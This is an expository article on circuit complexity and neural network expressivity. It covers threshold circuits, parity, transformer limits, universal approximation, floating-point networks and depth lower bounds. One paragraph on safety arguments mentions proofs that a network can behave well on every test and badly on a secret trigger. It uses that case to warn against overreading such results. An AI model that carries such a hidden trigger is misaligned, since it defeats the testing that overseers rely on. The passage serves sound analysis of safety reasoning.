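# Circuit complexity and neural networks: what expressivity proofs show, and what they say about AI safety

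## Circuits, threshold gates and the three claims a proof can make

Circuit complexity is the branch of theoretical computer science that classifies functions by the size and depth of the logic circuits that compute them. Researchers have applied it to neural networks since the 1980s, because a network without feedback loops is built much like a circuit, with simple units wired in layers and values flowing one way. This work produces expressivity proofs, which establish whether a given kind of network can compute a particular function with any setting of its weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour). Whether a stated training method can find such weights with a feasible amount of data and computation is a separate question, called learnability.

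The field's most common test function is parity, which outputs 1 when an odd number of input bits are 1. For example, 0111 gives 1 and 0110 gives 0. Parity is easy to compute by starting with a stored bit of 0 and flipping it at every 1 in the input, but it separates two important circuit classes, and small transformers fail to learn it.

### Circuits, size and depth

A Boolean circuit takes a fixed number of input bits and passes them through gates. An AND gate outputs 1 when all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate flips its single input. The wires never form a loop, and one gate supplies the output. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Depth is also the time the computation takes if every gate works as soon as its inputs are ready.

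Size and depth trade off against each other, as circuits for parity show. For two bits x and y, the formula (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y) computes parity with four gates and depth 3. For more bits, copies of this circuit can combine the bits in pairs, then the results in pairs, until one bit remains. When n is a power of two, this takes 4(n − 1) gates and depth 3 log₂ n, so a string of 1,024 bits needs 4,092 gates and depth 30. A flatter design has one AND gate for every input string with an odd number of 1s, all feeding into a single large OR gate. Its depth is 3 for every n, but it needs 2^(n−1) AND gates, which is 128 for eight bits and impractically many for a hundred.

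Each circuit handles inputs of a single length. To study how size and depth grow with input length, complexity theorists use a circuit family, which has one circuit for each length n. Polynomial size means that the number of gates stays below some fixed power of n, and constant depth means that a single bound on depth holds for every n.

This definition allows the circuits in a family to be unrelated to one another. As Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023) point out in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, this lets families of tiny circuits recognize sets of strings that no algorithm can decide. Suppose the family must accept the string of n ones exactly when the nth computer program eventually halts. For each n the right answer is a fixed yes or no, so a trivial circuit can output it, even though nobody could work out which trivial circuit to use. Uniformity excludes such families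 by requiring that one simple algorithm be able to write out the circuit for every length. DLOGTIME-uniformity, the strict version common in work on transformers, requires that questions such as what type gate 17 is and whether it feeds gate 40 be answerable in logarithmic time.

Papers differ on whether they require circuits to be uniform. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) considers only uniform circuits. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) uses the same class names for non-uniform circuits unless marked otherwise.

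### Four classes, and what separates them

Four classes come up repeatedly in proofs about neural networks. All of them limit circuits to polynomial size.

| Class | What the circuits may use | A member |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Constant depth; AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs | Adding two n-bit integers |
| TC0 | As AC0, with threshold gates as well | Parity |
| NC1 | Depth proportional to log n; at most two inputs per gate | Working out whether a Boolean formula with all its values filled in is true |
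| P/poly | Any depth | Deciding whether a given context-free grammar generates a given string |

Each class contains the one above it. AC0 lies inside TC0 because TC0 circuits have all the gates of AC0 circuits, plus threshold gates. TC0 lies inside NC1 because a logarithmic-depth tree of two-input gates can do the counting that a threshold gate does in one step. NC1 lies inside P/poly by definition.

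The first of these steps is the only one where the larger class has been proved to be strictly larger. In the early 1980s Ajtai, and independently Furst, Saxe and Sipser, proved that parity lies outside AC0. This means that constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates need more than polynomial size to compute parity, so the flat design above can't avoid growing too large. Majority, which outputs 1 when more than half of the input bits are 1, is outside AC0 too. Constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits with threshold gates can compute both functions, so AC0 is strictly smaller than TC0.

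Most specialists believe that TC0 is strictly smaller than NC1, but this is still a conjecture. It matters for problems such as deciding whether a long list of rearrangements of five objects, carried out in order, leaves every object where it started. A machine with a small fixed memory can solve this problem by reading the list once. But the problem is complete for NC1, as Strobl and colleagues explain, so if a TC0 family solved it, every problem in NC1 would also be in TC0. Claims that some constant-depth model cannot solve this problem, or cannot evaluate Boolean formulas, therefore normally carry the condition "if TC0 and NC1 differ". The hardness result in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* rests on an assumption of this kind.

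Mathematicians are a long way from removing the condition. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has proved that TC0 differs from P, the class of everything computable in polynomial time. Krishnan and Mossel (2026), in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, add that strong lower bounds are missing even for threshold circuits of depth three. Some unconditional results exist for uniform circuits. For example, Strobl and colleagues list the permanent of a matrix (a relative of the determinant in which every term has a plus sign) as provably outside uniform TC0. But these results don't cover the tasks that people usually want to rule out for neural networks.

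### The threshold gate

A threshold gate multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a set value. Written out, it outputs 1 when

a₁y₁ + a₂y₂ + … + aₘyₘ ≥ b

and 0 otherwise. With all weights equal to 1, setting b = m gives AND and setting b = 1 gives OR, while a value of b just above m/2 gives majority. A single input with weight −1 and b = 0 gives NOT.

The idea comes from neurophysiology. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) described an idealized neuron that either fires or does not. It fires when enough of its excitatory synapses are active within a short interval, unless an inhibitory synapse is active. Each synapse adds a delay of one time unit, and the wiring never changes. For nets "without circles", where no chain of neurons leads back to its start, they proved that each neuron can be described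 by a logical formula about which input neurons fired at which earlier moments, and that every formula of a certain form has a net that realizes it. That form excludes formulas that are true when all their parts are false, because a net with no active input has nothing to make it fire.

Their worked example models an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin for a moment, but only cold if the contact lasts longer. In their net, the "heat" neuron fires if the heat receptor fired one step earlier, or if the cold receptor fired three steps earlier and was silent two steps earlier.

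McCulloch and Pitts also proved that nets can compute the same things, apart from timing, if each active inhibitory synapse raises the threshold by one instead of vetoing firing outright. Under this rule, the neuron compares excitation minus inhibition with a fixed number, which makes it a threshold gate with weights of +1 and −1.

It follows almost at once that a feedforward network of such neurons is a threshold circuit. Each unit is a gate, and each connection with a nonzero weight is a wire. "Feedforward" means that there are no loops. The number of units is the size and the number of layers is the depth. So a family of these networks, one for each input length, with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many units, computes functions in TC0, and every function in non-uniform TC0 has such a family. (Many definitions of TC0 allow only unweighted majority gates. The class is the same,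 because majority circuits can simulate arbitrary weights with only a constant-factor increase in depth.)

Modern networks mostly use a different unit, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which outputs max(0, x) for a weighted sum x. Krishnan and Mossel give a short argument that a ReLU network can compute whatever a threshold circuit of similar size and depth can. Suppose the weights and the threshold b are integers, and let z be the weighted sum minus b. Then ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z) equals 1 if z is at least 0, and 0 if z is −1 or less. Since z is an integer, these are the only possible cases, so two ReLU units can replace each threshold gate.

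### One forward pass of a transformer

The transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, contains feedforward networks but adds a way of moving information between positions in a text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. In the attention part, the model computes a query vector qᵢ, a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ for each position i. For each i, the softmax function turns the scaled products qᵢ·kⱼ into positive weights that sum to 1, and position i receives the weighted average of the values vⱼ. In the feedforward part, a small ReLU network processes each position separately. Each part adds its result to the position's existing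 vector. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the probabilities for the next token.

A forward pass is one run of a transformer from input to next token. The number of layers does not depend on the length of the text, so constant-depth circuits are the natural comparison. If each number is stored in about log n bits, where n is the input length, TC0 circuits can compute a forward pass. We can pose parity to a transformer by giving it the bits as tokens and reading its answer from the output.

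### Three claims about parity

The claim "transformers can't do parity" can be false, true of some idealized transformers, or a fair description of what happens in training, depending on what the speaker means.

Giving a network's weights is enough to prove that some network computes parity. A feedforward network with one hidden layer of n threshold gates can do it. For transformers, Strobl and colleagues report a construction that Chiang and Cholak published in 2022, which uses softmax attention and position vectors chosen for the purpose. The sentence is therefore false if it is read as a claim about existence.

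A proof that no network of a given kind computes parity has to cover every possible setting of the weights, and the result depends on the kind of network. Hahn proved in 2020 that parity is out of reach for transformers with hard attention, where each position draws on the single highest-scoring position instead of an average. Hahn also has a negative result for softmax attention, which is compatible with Chiang and Cholak's result because it rests on two extra conditions. The model's predicted probabilities must approach the true ones as strings grow longer, and layer normalization (a rescaling step inside each layer) must include a fixed positive constant that limits how sharply outputs can change. To recognize parity in the basic sense, a transformer only has to give each string a probability on the correct side of one half.

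Containment results show that everything a kind of network computes lies inside some class. They belong with the impossibility proofs, but are easy to misread as showing what a network can compute. For example, parity is in TC0 and a forward pass fits inside TC0, so this theorem leaves open whether a forward pass can compute parity. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) makes the same point about theories that supply only upper bounds.

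The remaining claim is that training finds a network that computes parity. McCulloch and Pitts put this question aside in 1943. They aimed to calculate what a net does and to "find a net which will behave in a specified way" where one exists, and for the purposes of the theory they replaced a net that learns with an equivalent fixed one. Altabaa and colleagues tested the claim by training four-layer transformers on parity, with five random starting points at each setting. On eight-bit strings, with 65,536 training examples, accuracy on the training data itself ended between 49.7% and 59.1%, where guessing gives about 50%. Only 256 eight-bit strings exist, and a network of that size could very probably store the answer for every one, so the result looks like a failure of the search for weights rather than a limit on what the architecture can represent. Altabaa and colleagues interpret it the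 same way.

Someone guided by Hahn's theorem on hard attention would correctly expect transformers to fail at parity, but the experiment suggests that they fail for a reason the theorem leaves out. Strobl and colleagues note both that there are theoretical reasons to think transformers cannot recognize parity and that in practice transformers fail to learn it on strings of 2 to 50 bits. The practical failure is weak evidence for the theoretical limit, though a reader could easily take it as confirmation.

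People making safety arguments often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another. They may take a proof that some network behaves well on every test and badly on a secret trigger as a reason to expect such networks from ordinary training. They may take a proof that no single forward pass can carry out a computation as showing that a whole AI system can't either, even though the system may run thousands of passes. Or they may conclude that an architecture lacks a capability because a team failed to train it into a small model. Any of these conclusions might be right, but each needs evidence beyond the original result.

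### Questions to put to a proof

The first thing to check about a theorem is whether it concerns one forward pass or a model that writes intermediate text and reads it back. Altabaa and colleagues tested five pretrained language models with reasoning switched off, and none solved parity at 128 bits. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at that length, and they do not list parity among the exceptions. The type of attention also matters, as Hahn's theorem shows. Position vectors and normalization matter too.

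The next question is what resources the proof allows, and which of them may grow with the input. Precision, the number of bits used for each number inside the network, can by itself determine whether a function is computable. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that a constant number of bits confines softmax transformers to AC0, which does not contain parity. Requiring exact output can matter just as much. Krishnan and Mossel describe a function of n bits, with real-number outputs, that no ReLU network of polynomial width computes exactly unless its depth grows nearly in proportion to n. Yet polynomial-size threshold circuits of constant depth compute its output to any polynomial number of binary digits, so the lower bound does not matter to someone who needs only the first fifty.

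An impossibility theorem of this kind usually guarantees at least one wrong answer at infinitely many input lengths, so a model could still be right on almost everything a user will ever type. Real models also have a maximum input length, and up to any fixed length a large enough lookup table can compute any function. Strobl and colleagues reply that maximum lengths keep growing and that some of the predicted failures seem to appear on quite short strings. Their reply is reasonable, but it relies on experiments, which need careful interpretation, as the parity example showed.

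Check also for unproved assumptions, above all that TC0 and NC1 differ, and for whether the circuit families are uniform.

Finally, a result may cover training, in which case it should specify the training method, the data and the amount of computation. Most results do not cover training. Of the seven theories of transformer ability that Altabaa and colleagues compared, six concern only expressivity. The seventh gives one criterion for when learning is hard, which applies only to Boolean functions on uniformly random inputs.

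## How to construct a feedforward network that computes a given function

The most direct way to prove expressivity is to write down a network's weights and check its output on every input. This works for every function on n bits, because a large enough network can store the function as a table. The table is usually enormous, so building a small network requires finding structure in the function, and that structure tends to shorten the check as well.

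### The lookup table

An input is accepted if the function outputs 1 on it. The lookup-table network has one hidden threshold gate for each accepted input, which fires only on that input. For an accepted input a, the gate's weight on each bit is +1 if that bit of a is 1 and −1 if it is 0, and its threshold is the number of 1s in a. Each bit in which an input differs from a lowers the weighted sum by 1, so the sum reaches the threshold only when the input equals a. For a = 0110, the weights are −1, +1, +1, −1 and the threshold is 2. The input 0110 gives a sum of 2, 0111 gives 1, and 1001 gives −2. An output gate with all weights 1 and threshold 1 then takes the OR of the hidden gates.

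The network has depth 2 and one hidden gate per accepted input. If the function accepts more than half of all inputs, the network uses fewer gates when each hidden gate detects a rejected input instead and the output gate fires only if no hidden gate does (weights −1, threshold 0). This construction therefore never needs more than 2^(n−1) hidden gates. Parity reaches this maximum, as its flat circuit did in the previous section.

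A network that implements a lookup table can be small if the table has few entries. For example, one gate can recognize a single 1,000-bit password, even though there are 2^1000 possible strings. The same holds for real-valued inputs. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, credits Nilsson with an early proof that a network with one internal layer can split any M points into any two groups. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Expressive Power of ReLU and Step Networks under Floating-Point Operations*, store arbitrary input-output pairs by building gates that detect whether an input lies in a small cube. The number of parameters grows only in proportion to the number of pairs.

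### Parity by counting

Parity depends only on how many input bits are 1, and threshold gates are good at counting. Use n hidden gates, where gate k fires when at least k inputs are 1. The output gate adds the hidden values with alternating signs. For n = 4, these are all the weights:

| Gate | Weights | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 on the input bits | 1 |
| Hidden 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 on the input bits | 2 |
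| Hidden 3 | 1, 1, 1, 1 on the input bits | 3 |
| Hidden 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 on the input bits | 4 |
| Output | +1, −1, +1, −1 on the hidden gates | 1 |

There are sixteen possible inputs, but the hidden gates respond only to the number of 1s, so five cases cover them all:

| Number of 1s | Hidden gates 1 to 4 | Weighted sum at the output | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
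| 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |

The same argument works for any n. If s inputs are 1, the first s hidden gates output 1, and the alternating sum of those outputs is 1 when s is odd and 0 when s is even.

For n = 20, the counting network has 21 threshold gates and 420 connections, while the lookup table needs 524,288 hidden gates and about 11 million connections. But a network with fewer gates can have more connections. The counting network computes the parity of 1,024 bits with 1,025 gates, while the tree of two-input gates in the previous section uses 4,092. Yet the counting network has about 1.05 million connections, compared with the tree's 7,161, because each of its hidden gates is connected to every input. It therefore helps to check whether a paper counts gates or connections when it reports the size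 of a construction.

The same hidden layer, in which gate k outputs 1 when at least k inputs are 1, can be used to compute any function that depends only on the number of 1s. If g(s) is the desired output for s ones, hidden gate k gets the output weight g(k) − g(k − 1). When s inputs are 1, the weights of the active gates add up to g(s) − g(0), because the terms in between cancel. With a threshold of 1 − g(0), the output gate therefore outputs 1 exactly when g(s) = 1. For majority, g changes only once, from 0 to 1, so only one output weight is nonzero.

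Networks of ReLU units can use the same idea. With four input bits and s ones, the sum

ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 2) − 2·ReLU(s − 3)

comes to 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 as s goes from 0 to 4. Its graph is a zigzag that passes through the right value at every whole number.

### Continuous functions

For real-valued inputs the usual aim is to approximate the function to within a chosen error. The classical theorems concern networks with one hidden layer, which compute sums of the form

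G(x) = α₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + α_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N).

Here x is a vector of d real inputs, N is the number of hidden units, and σ is the activation function that each unit applies to its weighted sum. The output is a plain sum with no threshold.

Cybenko took σ to be any continuous sigmoidal function, one that tends to 0 far to the left and to 1 far to the right. He proved that for every continuous function f on the cube [0,1]^d and every ε > 0, some G of this form stays within ε of f at every point of the cube. He argued by contradiction, so his proof doesn't construct the network. If the sums could not get close to some continuous function, then by a standard theorem of functional analysis there would be a nonzero distribution of positive and negative weight over the cube against which every possible unit averages to zero. He showed that no such distribution exists when σ is sigmoidal.

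Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, showed that one hidden layer is enough with any bounded, nonconstant activation, S-shaped or not, if the error is averaged over the inputs. This average can be small even if the error is large on a small share of inputs. To bound the error at every point, Hornik also required the activation to be continuous.

ReLU is unbounded, so neither theorem applies to it directly. In 1993, Leshno, Lin, Pinkus and Schocken proved a theorem that does cover ReLU. Among activation functions without very wild discontinuities, one hidden layer is universal exactly when the activation is not a polynomial. A quadratic σ fails, for example, because every G is then at most quadratic, however many units it has.

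### A proof in one dimension

With a single input, a universality proof can name every weight. Suppose f is defined on [0,1] and never changes faster than some rate L, so that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y|. Cut the interval into N equal pieces, numbered from 0, and let cₖ be the value of f at the midpoint of piece k. Let H(z) be the step function that is 1 when z ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. The network is

G(x) = c₀ + (c₁ − c₀)·H(x − 1/N) + (c₂ − c₁)·H(x − 2/N) + … + (c_{N−1} − c_{N−2})·H(x − (N−1)/N).

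On piece k, the first k steps have switched on and their jumps add up to cₖ − c₀, so G equals cₖ. The counting network relies on the same cancellation. Every point lies within 1/(2N) of the midpoint of its piece, so the error is at most L/(2N). The network has N − 1 hidden units.

Take f(x) = x², for which L = 2 on this interval. With four pieces the network is

G(x) = 1/64 + (1/8)·H(x − 1/4) + (1/4)·H(x − 1/2) + (3/8)·H(x − 3/4).

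The formula promises an error of at most 1/4, and the true maximum is 15/64, at x = 1. An error of 0.01 takes 100 pieces and 99 units. (If f is continuous but has no maximum rate of change, some N still works for every ε, but the argument no longer gives a formula for it.)

A steep enough smooth sigmoid can replace each step. Let σ be the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and replace H(x − k/N) with σ(M(x − k/N)) for a large number M. Close to a jump, one sigmoid is partway between 0 and 1 and all the others are almost exactly 0 or 1, so G lies between two neighbouring values of c, both of which are near f(x). In the 99-unit network for x², M = 7,000 puts every sigmoid within 0.001 of 0 or 1 when x is at least 0.001 from its jump, and the total error stays below 0.015.

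ReLU units do far better here, because they can join points on the curve with straight lines. Each unit changes the slope at one point. With N pieces and a second derivative of at most K, the error is at most K/(8N²). For x² this means that five units achieve an error of 0.01:

G(x) = 0.2·ReLU(x) + 0.4·[ReLU(x − 0.2) + ReLU(x − 0.4) + ReLU(x − 0.6) + ReLU(x − 0.8)].

So the choice of activation, which hardly matters to the universality theorems, changes the cost of this example by a factor of twenty.

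### What the theorems leave out

The classical theorems put no limit on N. As Beshkov (2026) remarks in *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks*, they guarantee that a suitable network exists but leave open which networks are suitable. Constructions like the one above need far more units as the number of inputs grows. In d dimensions, a natural building block is a bump, a function that is positive near one point and zero elsewhere. Beshkov builds a pyramid-shaped bump centred at a from 2d hidden ReLU units and one more at the output. Two hidden units per coordinate compute the distance |xᵢ − aᵢ| as ReLU(xᵢ − aᵢ) + ReLU(aᵢ − xᵢ), and the last unit outputs 1 minus the sum of these distances, or 0 if that is negative. One bump needs only 2d + 1 units, but a grid with ten bumps along each axis has 10^d bumps, or ten billion for a function of ten variables.

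The theorems also put no limit on the size of the weights. The sigmoid network for x² needed weights of 7,000 to reach a modest accuracy, and a smaller error would require steeper sigmoids and therefore larger weights.

The theorem does not constrain the network's output outside the chosen region. At x = 10, the five-unit ReLU network that approximates x² outputs 17.2 instead of 100, and it outputs 0 for every negative x. Different weights could give other values there and still satisfy the theorem.

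Like most expressivity results, the theorems also leave out training.

### Barron's bound

In 1993 Andrew Barron found a large class of functions for which the number of units does not have to grow exponentially with the number of inputs. He described a function f by its Fourier transform f̂, which splits it into waves, and defined

C = ∫ |ω| |f̂(ω)| dω.

The constant C adds up the sizes of the waves that make up the function, each multiplied by its frequency |ω|, so C is large for functions with a lot of rapid variation. Barron proved that for inputs in a ball of radius r, some network with N sigmoidal units has a mean squared error of at most (2rC)²/N. The input dimension d does not appear in this bound, so if 2rC = 2, 400 units are enough for a root-mean-square error of at most 0.1 with any number of inputs.

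The proof uses random sampling. Barron wrote f as an average over an infinite collection of units and considered drawing N of them at random. The expected squared error of the sample average falls in proportion to 1/N. At least one sample must have a squared error no larger than the expected value, and averaging the N units in that sample gives the network.

Choosing the hidden units to suit f matters. Barron also showed that if N functions are fixed in advance and only the output weights can vary, the worst squared error over functions with the same C falls no faster than about N^(−2/d). At that rate, with 20 inputs, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many functions.

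Barron's bound covers only average error, so the network may be badly wrong on rare inputs. C can also grow exponentially with d, and then so does the number of units needed to keep the bound small. C grows more slowly for parity, which on bit strings equals (1 − cos(πs))/2, where s is the sum of the bits. Apart from a constant, this is a single wave with frequency π√n and amplitude 1/2, so C is π√n/2. The strings lie in a ball of radius √n/2, so the bound is (πn/2)²/N. For a fixed average error, the number of units therefore grows like n², which is far fewer than a table needs but more than the n hidden gates of the counting network.

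### Most functions need enormous networks

Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that functions with small circuits are extremely rare. There are 2^n strings of n bits, and a function may output 0 or 1 on each, so there are 2^(2^n) functions. In a circuit with s two-input gates, each gate computes one of 16 possible functions of two bits and takes its inputs from among the n input bits and the s gates. Each gate therefore has at most 16(n + s)² options, so there are at most (16(n + s)²)^s circuits. If this number is smaller than 2^(2^n), some functions have no circuit of that size.

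There are 2^1,048,576 Boolean functions of 20 input bits, and circuits of 30,000 gates can compute fewer than 2^1,012,500 of them. So fewer than one function in 2^36,000 has a circuit that small. In general, almost every function of n bits needs on the order of 2^n/n gates.

Threshold gates with real-valued weights need a different count, because there are infinitely many possible weights but only finitely many distinct behaviours. Thomas Cover's 1965 formula for the number of ways a flat boundary can divide a set of points implies that a gate with m inputs has at most 2^(nm+1) distinct behaviours over the 2^n input strings. Multiplying these bounds over all the gates shows that a fixed wiring diagram with W weights can compute at most 2^((n+1)W) functions. To cover every function of 20 bits, the diagram therefore needs at least 49,933 weights, compared with 420 in the counting network for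 20-bit parity.

By this measure, the lookup table is a reasonable construction for a typical function. For 20-bit inputs, it uses 11 million connections, about 220 times the minimum for any wiring diagram fixed in advance. Large savings are possible only for functions with structure that a network can exploit, such as parity.

This is consistent with the universality theorems, which let the number of units depend on the function. Universality therefore doesn't guarantee that a small network exists for a given task, and for most functions none does. Shannon's proof doesn't identify any specific hard function, so showing that a particular function needs a large network takes other methods.

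### What changes with floating-point numbers

The theorems so far assume exact arithmetic on real numbers. Computers round the result of every operation to a floating-point number, which has a fixed number of digits and a limited range. This rounding can break a construction that is correct in exact arithmetic. Park and colleagues give the example (1/δ) × (1 + δ − 1), which equals 1. If δ is small enough, the computer rounds 1 + δ to 1, and the expression evaluates to 0.

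However, there are only finitely many floating-point inputs, so we can look for a network that matches the function exactly at each one, up to rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any function f on [−1,1]^d, continuous or not, some floating-point network outputs the correctly rounded value of f at every floating-point input in that region. The theorem holds for ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and most other common activations. It also covers interval analysis, a method for certifying that small changes to an input leave the output unchanged.

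More surprisingly, the result also holds for the identity activation, σ(x) = x. Over the real numbers, a network with this activation can compute only affine functions, which are weighted sums plus a constant, but floating-point rounding makes it nonlinear. In the 16-bit format, the numbers just above 1 are about 0.00098 apart, so adding 1 to x and then subtracting 1 turns 0.0004 into 0 but 0.0006 into about 0.00098. These two operations produce a step function, and steps are enough to build a lookup table. Hwang and colleagues deduce that a program using only floating-point addition and multiplication, with no branches or loops, can reproduce any program that takes finite numbers as input, always halts and returns a number.

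Some activations that are universal over the reals are not universal in floating-point arithmetic. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026) show in *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* that networks with a correctly rounded cosine cannot give different outputs for 0 and the smallest positive number if they must also handle moderately large inputs. A weight large enough to separate the two values would make the large inputs overflow. With a smaller weight, either both values reach the cosine so close to 0 that it rounds to 1, or their difference is lost to rounding when a much larger bias is added. In general, for any two different inputs, some first-layer unit must be able to produce different outputs. Park and colleagues prove that a slightly stronger version of this condition is sufficient for four layers of unlimited width to represent every function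 on the domain.

Floating-point sums depend on the order in which the computer adds the terms, and graphics processors often use orders that depend on the hardware. Park and colleagues prove that for every order, some network computes the target function. But the network's weights may depend on the order, so the same weights might compute something else on a different machine.

The values of a differentiable function of real numbers determine its gradient. Software, however, computes gradients by automatic differentiation, which multiplies stored derivatives layer by layer and rounds at each step. *Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions* (Park, Park and Hwang, 2026) proves that a network's values and computed gradients can be chosen almost independently. For example, a network can give the right output everywhere while its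 computed gradient is zero everywhere. The proof shows only that such networks exist, but it means that a computed gradient alone doesn't prove how a network's output responds to its input.

Finite precision also simplifies the counting argument. A fixed architecture with W 16-bit weights has at most 2^(16W) settings, so it can compute at most that many functions. The 16-bit format has 30,721 numbers between −1 and 1. To be able to compute every yes-or-no function of one such number, the architecture needs at least 1,921 weights. It needs at least about 59 million for two inputs and 1.8 trillion for three.

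## How to show that no small feedforward network computes a function

An impossibility proof has to rule out infinitely many settings of the weights, and Shannon's counting argument can't do this for a specific function. The usual method is to find a property that every small network of a given kind has and the function lacks.

### One gate cannot compute XOR

XOR is parity for two bits. Suppose that a threshold gate with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold b computes it. Each of the four inputs imposes a condition:

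- 00 must give 0, so 0 < b.
- 10 must give 1, so w₁ ≥ b.
- 01 must give 1, so w₂ ≥ b.
- 11 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ < b.

Adding w₁ ≥ b and w₂ ≥ b gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2b. Since b is positive, w₁ + w₂ > b, which contradicts the condition from the input 11. No real weights satisfy all four conditions, however large or precise they are. The proof also covers parity on more bits, because fixing all but two bits at 0 leaves a gate that would have to compute XOR.

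In the 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied a more powerful device. Its output gate takes a weighted sum of features, and each feature can be any yes-or-no function of a limited number of input bits. They proved that the device can compute the parity of n bits only if at least one feature depends on all n. They also proved that deciding whether a black-and-white figure is connected requires features that depend on more and more pixels as the picture grows.

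The parity proof is short. If every feature depends on at most k bits, the weighted sum minus the threshold is a polynomial of degree at most k in the input bits. Averaging it over all inputs with the same number s of 1s gives a polynomial in s, also of degree at most k. For s from 0 to n, this polynomial must be negative when s is even and positive when s is odd, once the threshold is lowered very slightly to remove any zeros. It therefore changes sign n times, so its degree, and hence k, must be at least n.

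A second layer of threshold gates removes the obstacle if the hidden gates can depend on every bit, as they do in the counting network. For XOR, the hidden gates are OR and AND, and the output gate fires when OR minus AND is at least 1. So the familiar claim that Minsky and Papert showed that neural networks can't compute XOR is true only of a single gate.

### Two layers against three

Inner product modulo 2 takes two n-bit strings, x and y, and outputs 1 when an odd number of positions have a 1 in both. A network of depth three computes it with n AND gates, one per position, followed by the counting network for parity. The whole network has 2n + 1 gates, and every weight is 1 or −1.

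In 1987 András Hajnal, Wolfgang Maass and colleagues proved that computing the function at depth two requires exponentially many gates if all weights are integers of at most polynomial size. Their argument starts at the output gate, whose weights have absolute values that sum to W. The gate's weighted sum is at least b on inputs where the function is 1 and at most b − 1 where it is 0, so the averages over the two sets of inputs differ by at least 1. The hidden gates together produce this difference, so the rate at which at least one of them fires must differ by at least 1/W between the two sets. Complexity theorists call this the discriminator lemma.

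A hidden gate with small weights can produce only a small gap. The gate compares u·x + v·y with a threshold, where u and v are its weights on the two strings. If u·x takes only M different values, we can group the strings x by that value. Within a group, only y determines whether the gate fires. The inputs that make it fire therefore form at most M "rectangles", each of which pairs every member of some set of x's with every member of some set of y's. By Lindsey's lemma, the number of inputs in a rectangle whose inner product modulo 2 is 0 differs from the number whose inner product is 1 by at most 2^(3n/2), out of 2^(2n) inputs in total. The gate's firing rates on these two kinds of input can therefore differ by at most about 2M/2^(n/2).

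Together, the two steps imply that W is at least about 2^(n/2)/(2M). With n = 100 and integer weights between −10 and 10, M is at most 1,001, and a depth-two network needs more than 50 billion hidden gates, compared with 201 at depth three.

This proof needs the limit on weights because with large weights u·x can take a different value for each of the 2^n strings. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) reports that exponential bounds for inner product modulo 2 still hold when only one of the two layers has polynomial weights. If both layers can have weights of any size, proving even a superpolynomial bound is an open problem.

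### Counting oscillations

Networks with real-valued inputs allow a different proof, which places no limit on the weights. Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, used the tent map, which rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval [0,1] and falls back to 0 on the second. Two ReLU units compute it on this interval:

m(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2).

The map sends each half of [0,1] onto the whole interval, so applying it twice gives a graph with two tents. Each further application doubles the number of tents, so after k applications the graph has 2^k straight pieces and 2^(k−1) peaks. For k = 10, the graph has 1,024 pieces and 512 peaks. A network with ten hidden layers of two units each computes this function exactly.

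Shallow networks need many more units to produce so many pieces. Each ReLU unit adds at most one bend to each straight piece of its input, so a layer of w units multiplies the number of pieces by at most w + 1. For k = 10, this gives the following minimum sizes:

| Hidden layers | Fewest units that could give 1,024 pieces | Units in a direct construction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 62 | 64 |
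| 5 | 15 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 |

At this size, a network needs many units if it has one hidden layer and a manageable number if it has two, and five layers do as well as ten. The gap between shallow and deep networks grows with k. When k = 100, a network with 100 hidden layers needs 200 units, while one with two hidden layers needs more than two quadrillion.

The count also limits how closely a small network can approximate the target. For k = 10, the target crosses the height 1/2 once on each of its 1,024 pieces. A network with one hidden layer of 100 units crosses that height at most 101 times. Between crossings, the network stays on one side of 1/2 while the target keeps switching, so the network is often on the wrong side. Adding up the errors shows that its average error is at least 0.1. For comparison, a network that always outputs 1/2 has an average error of 0.25.

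The general theorem in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) is that for every sufficiently large L, some ReLU network with depth and size of order L² computes a function that no ReLU network with depth at most L and at most 2^L units approximates to an average error below 1/32.

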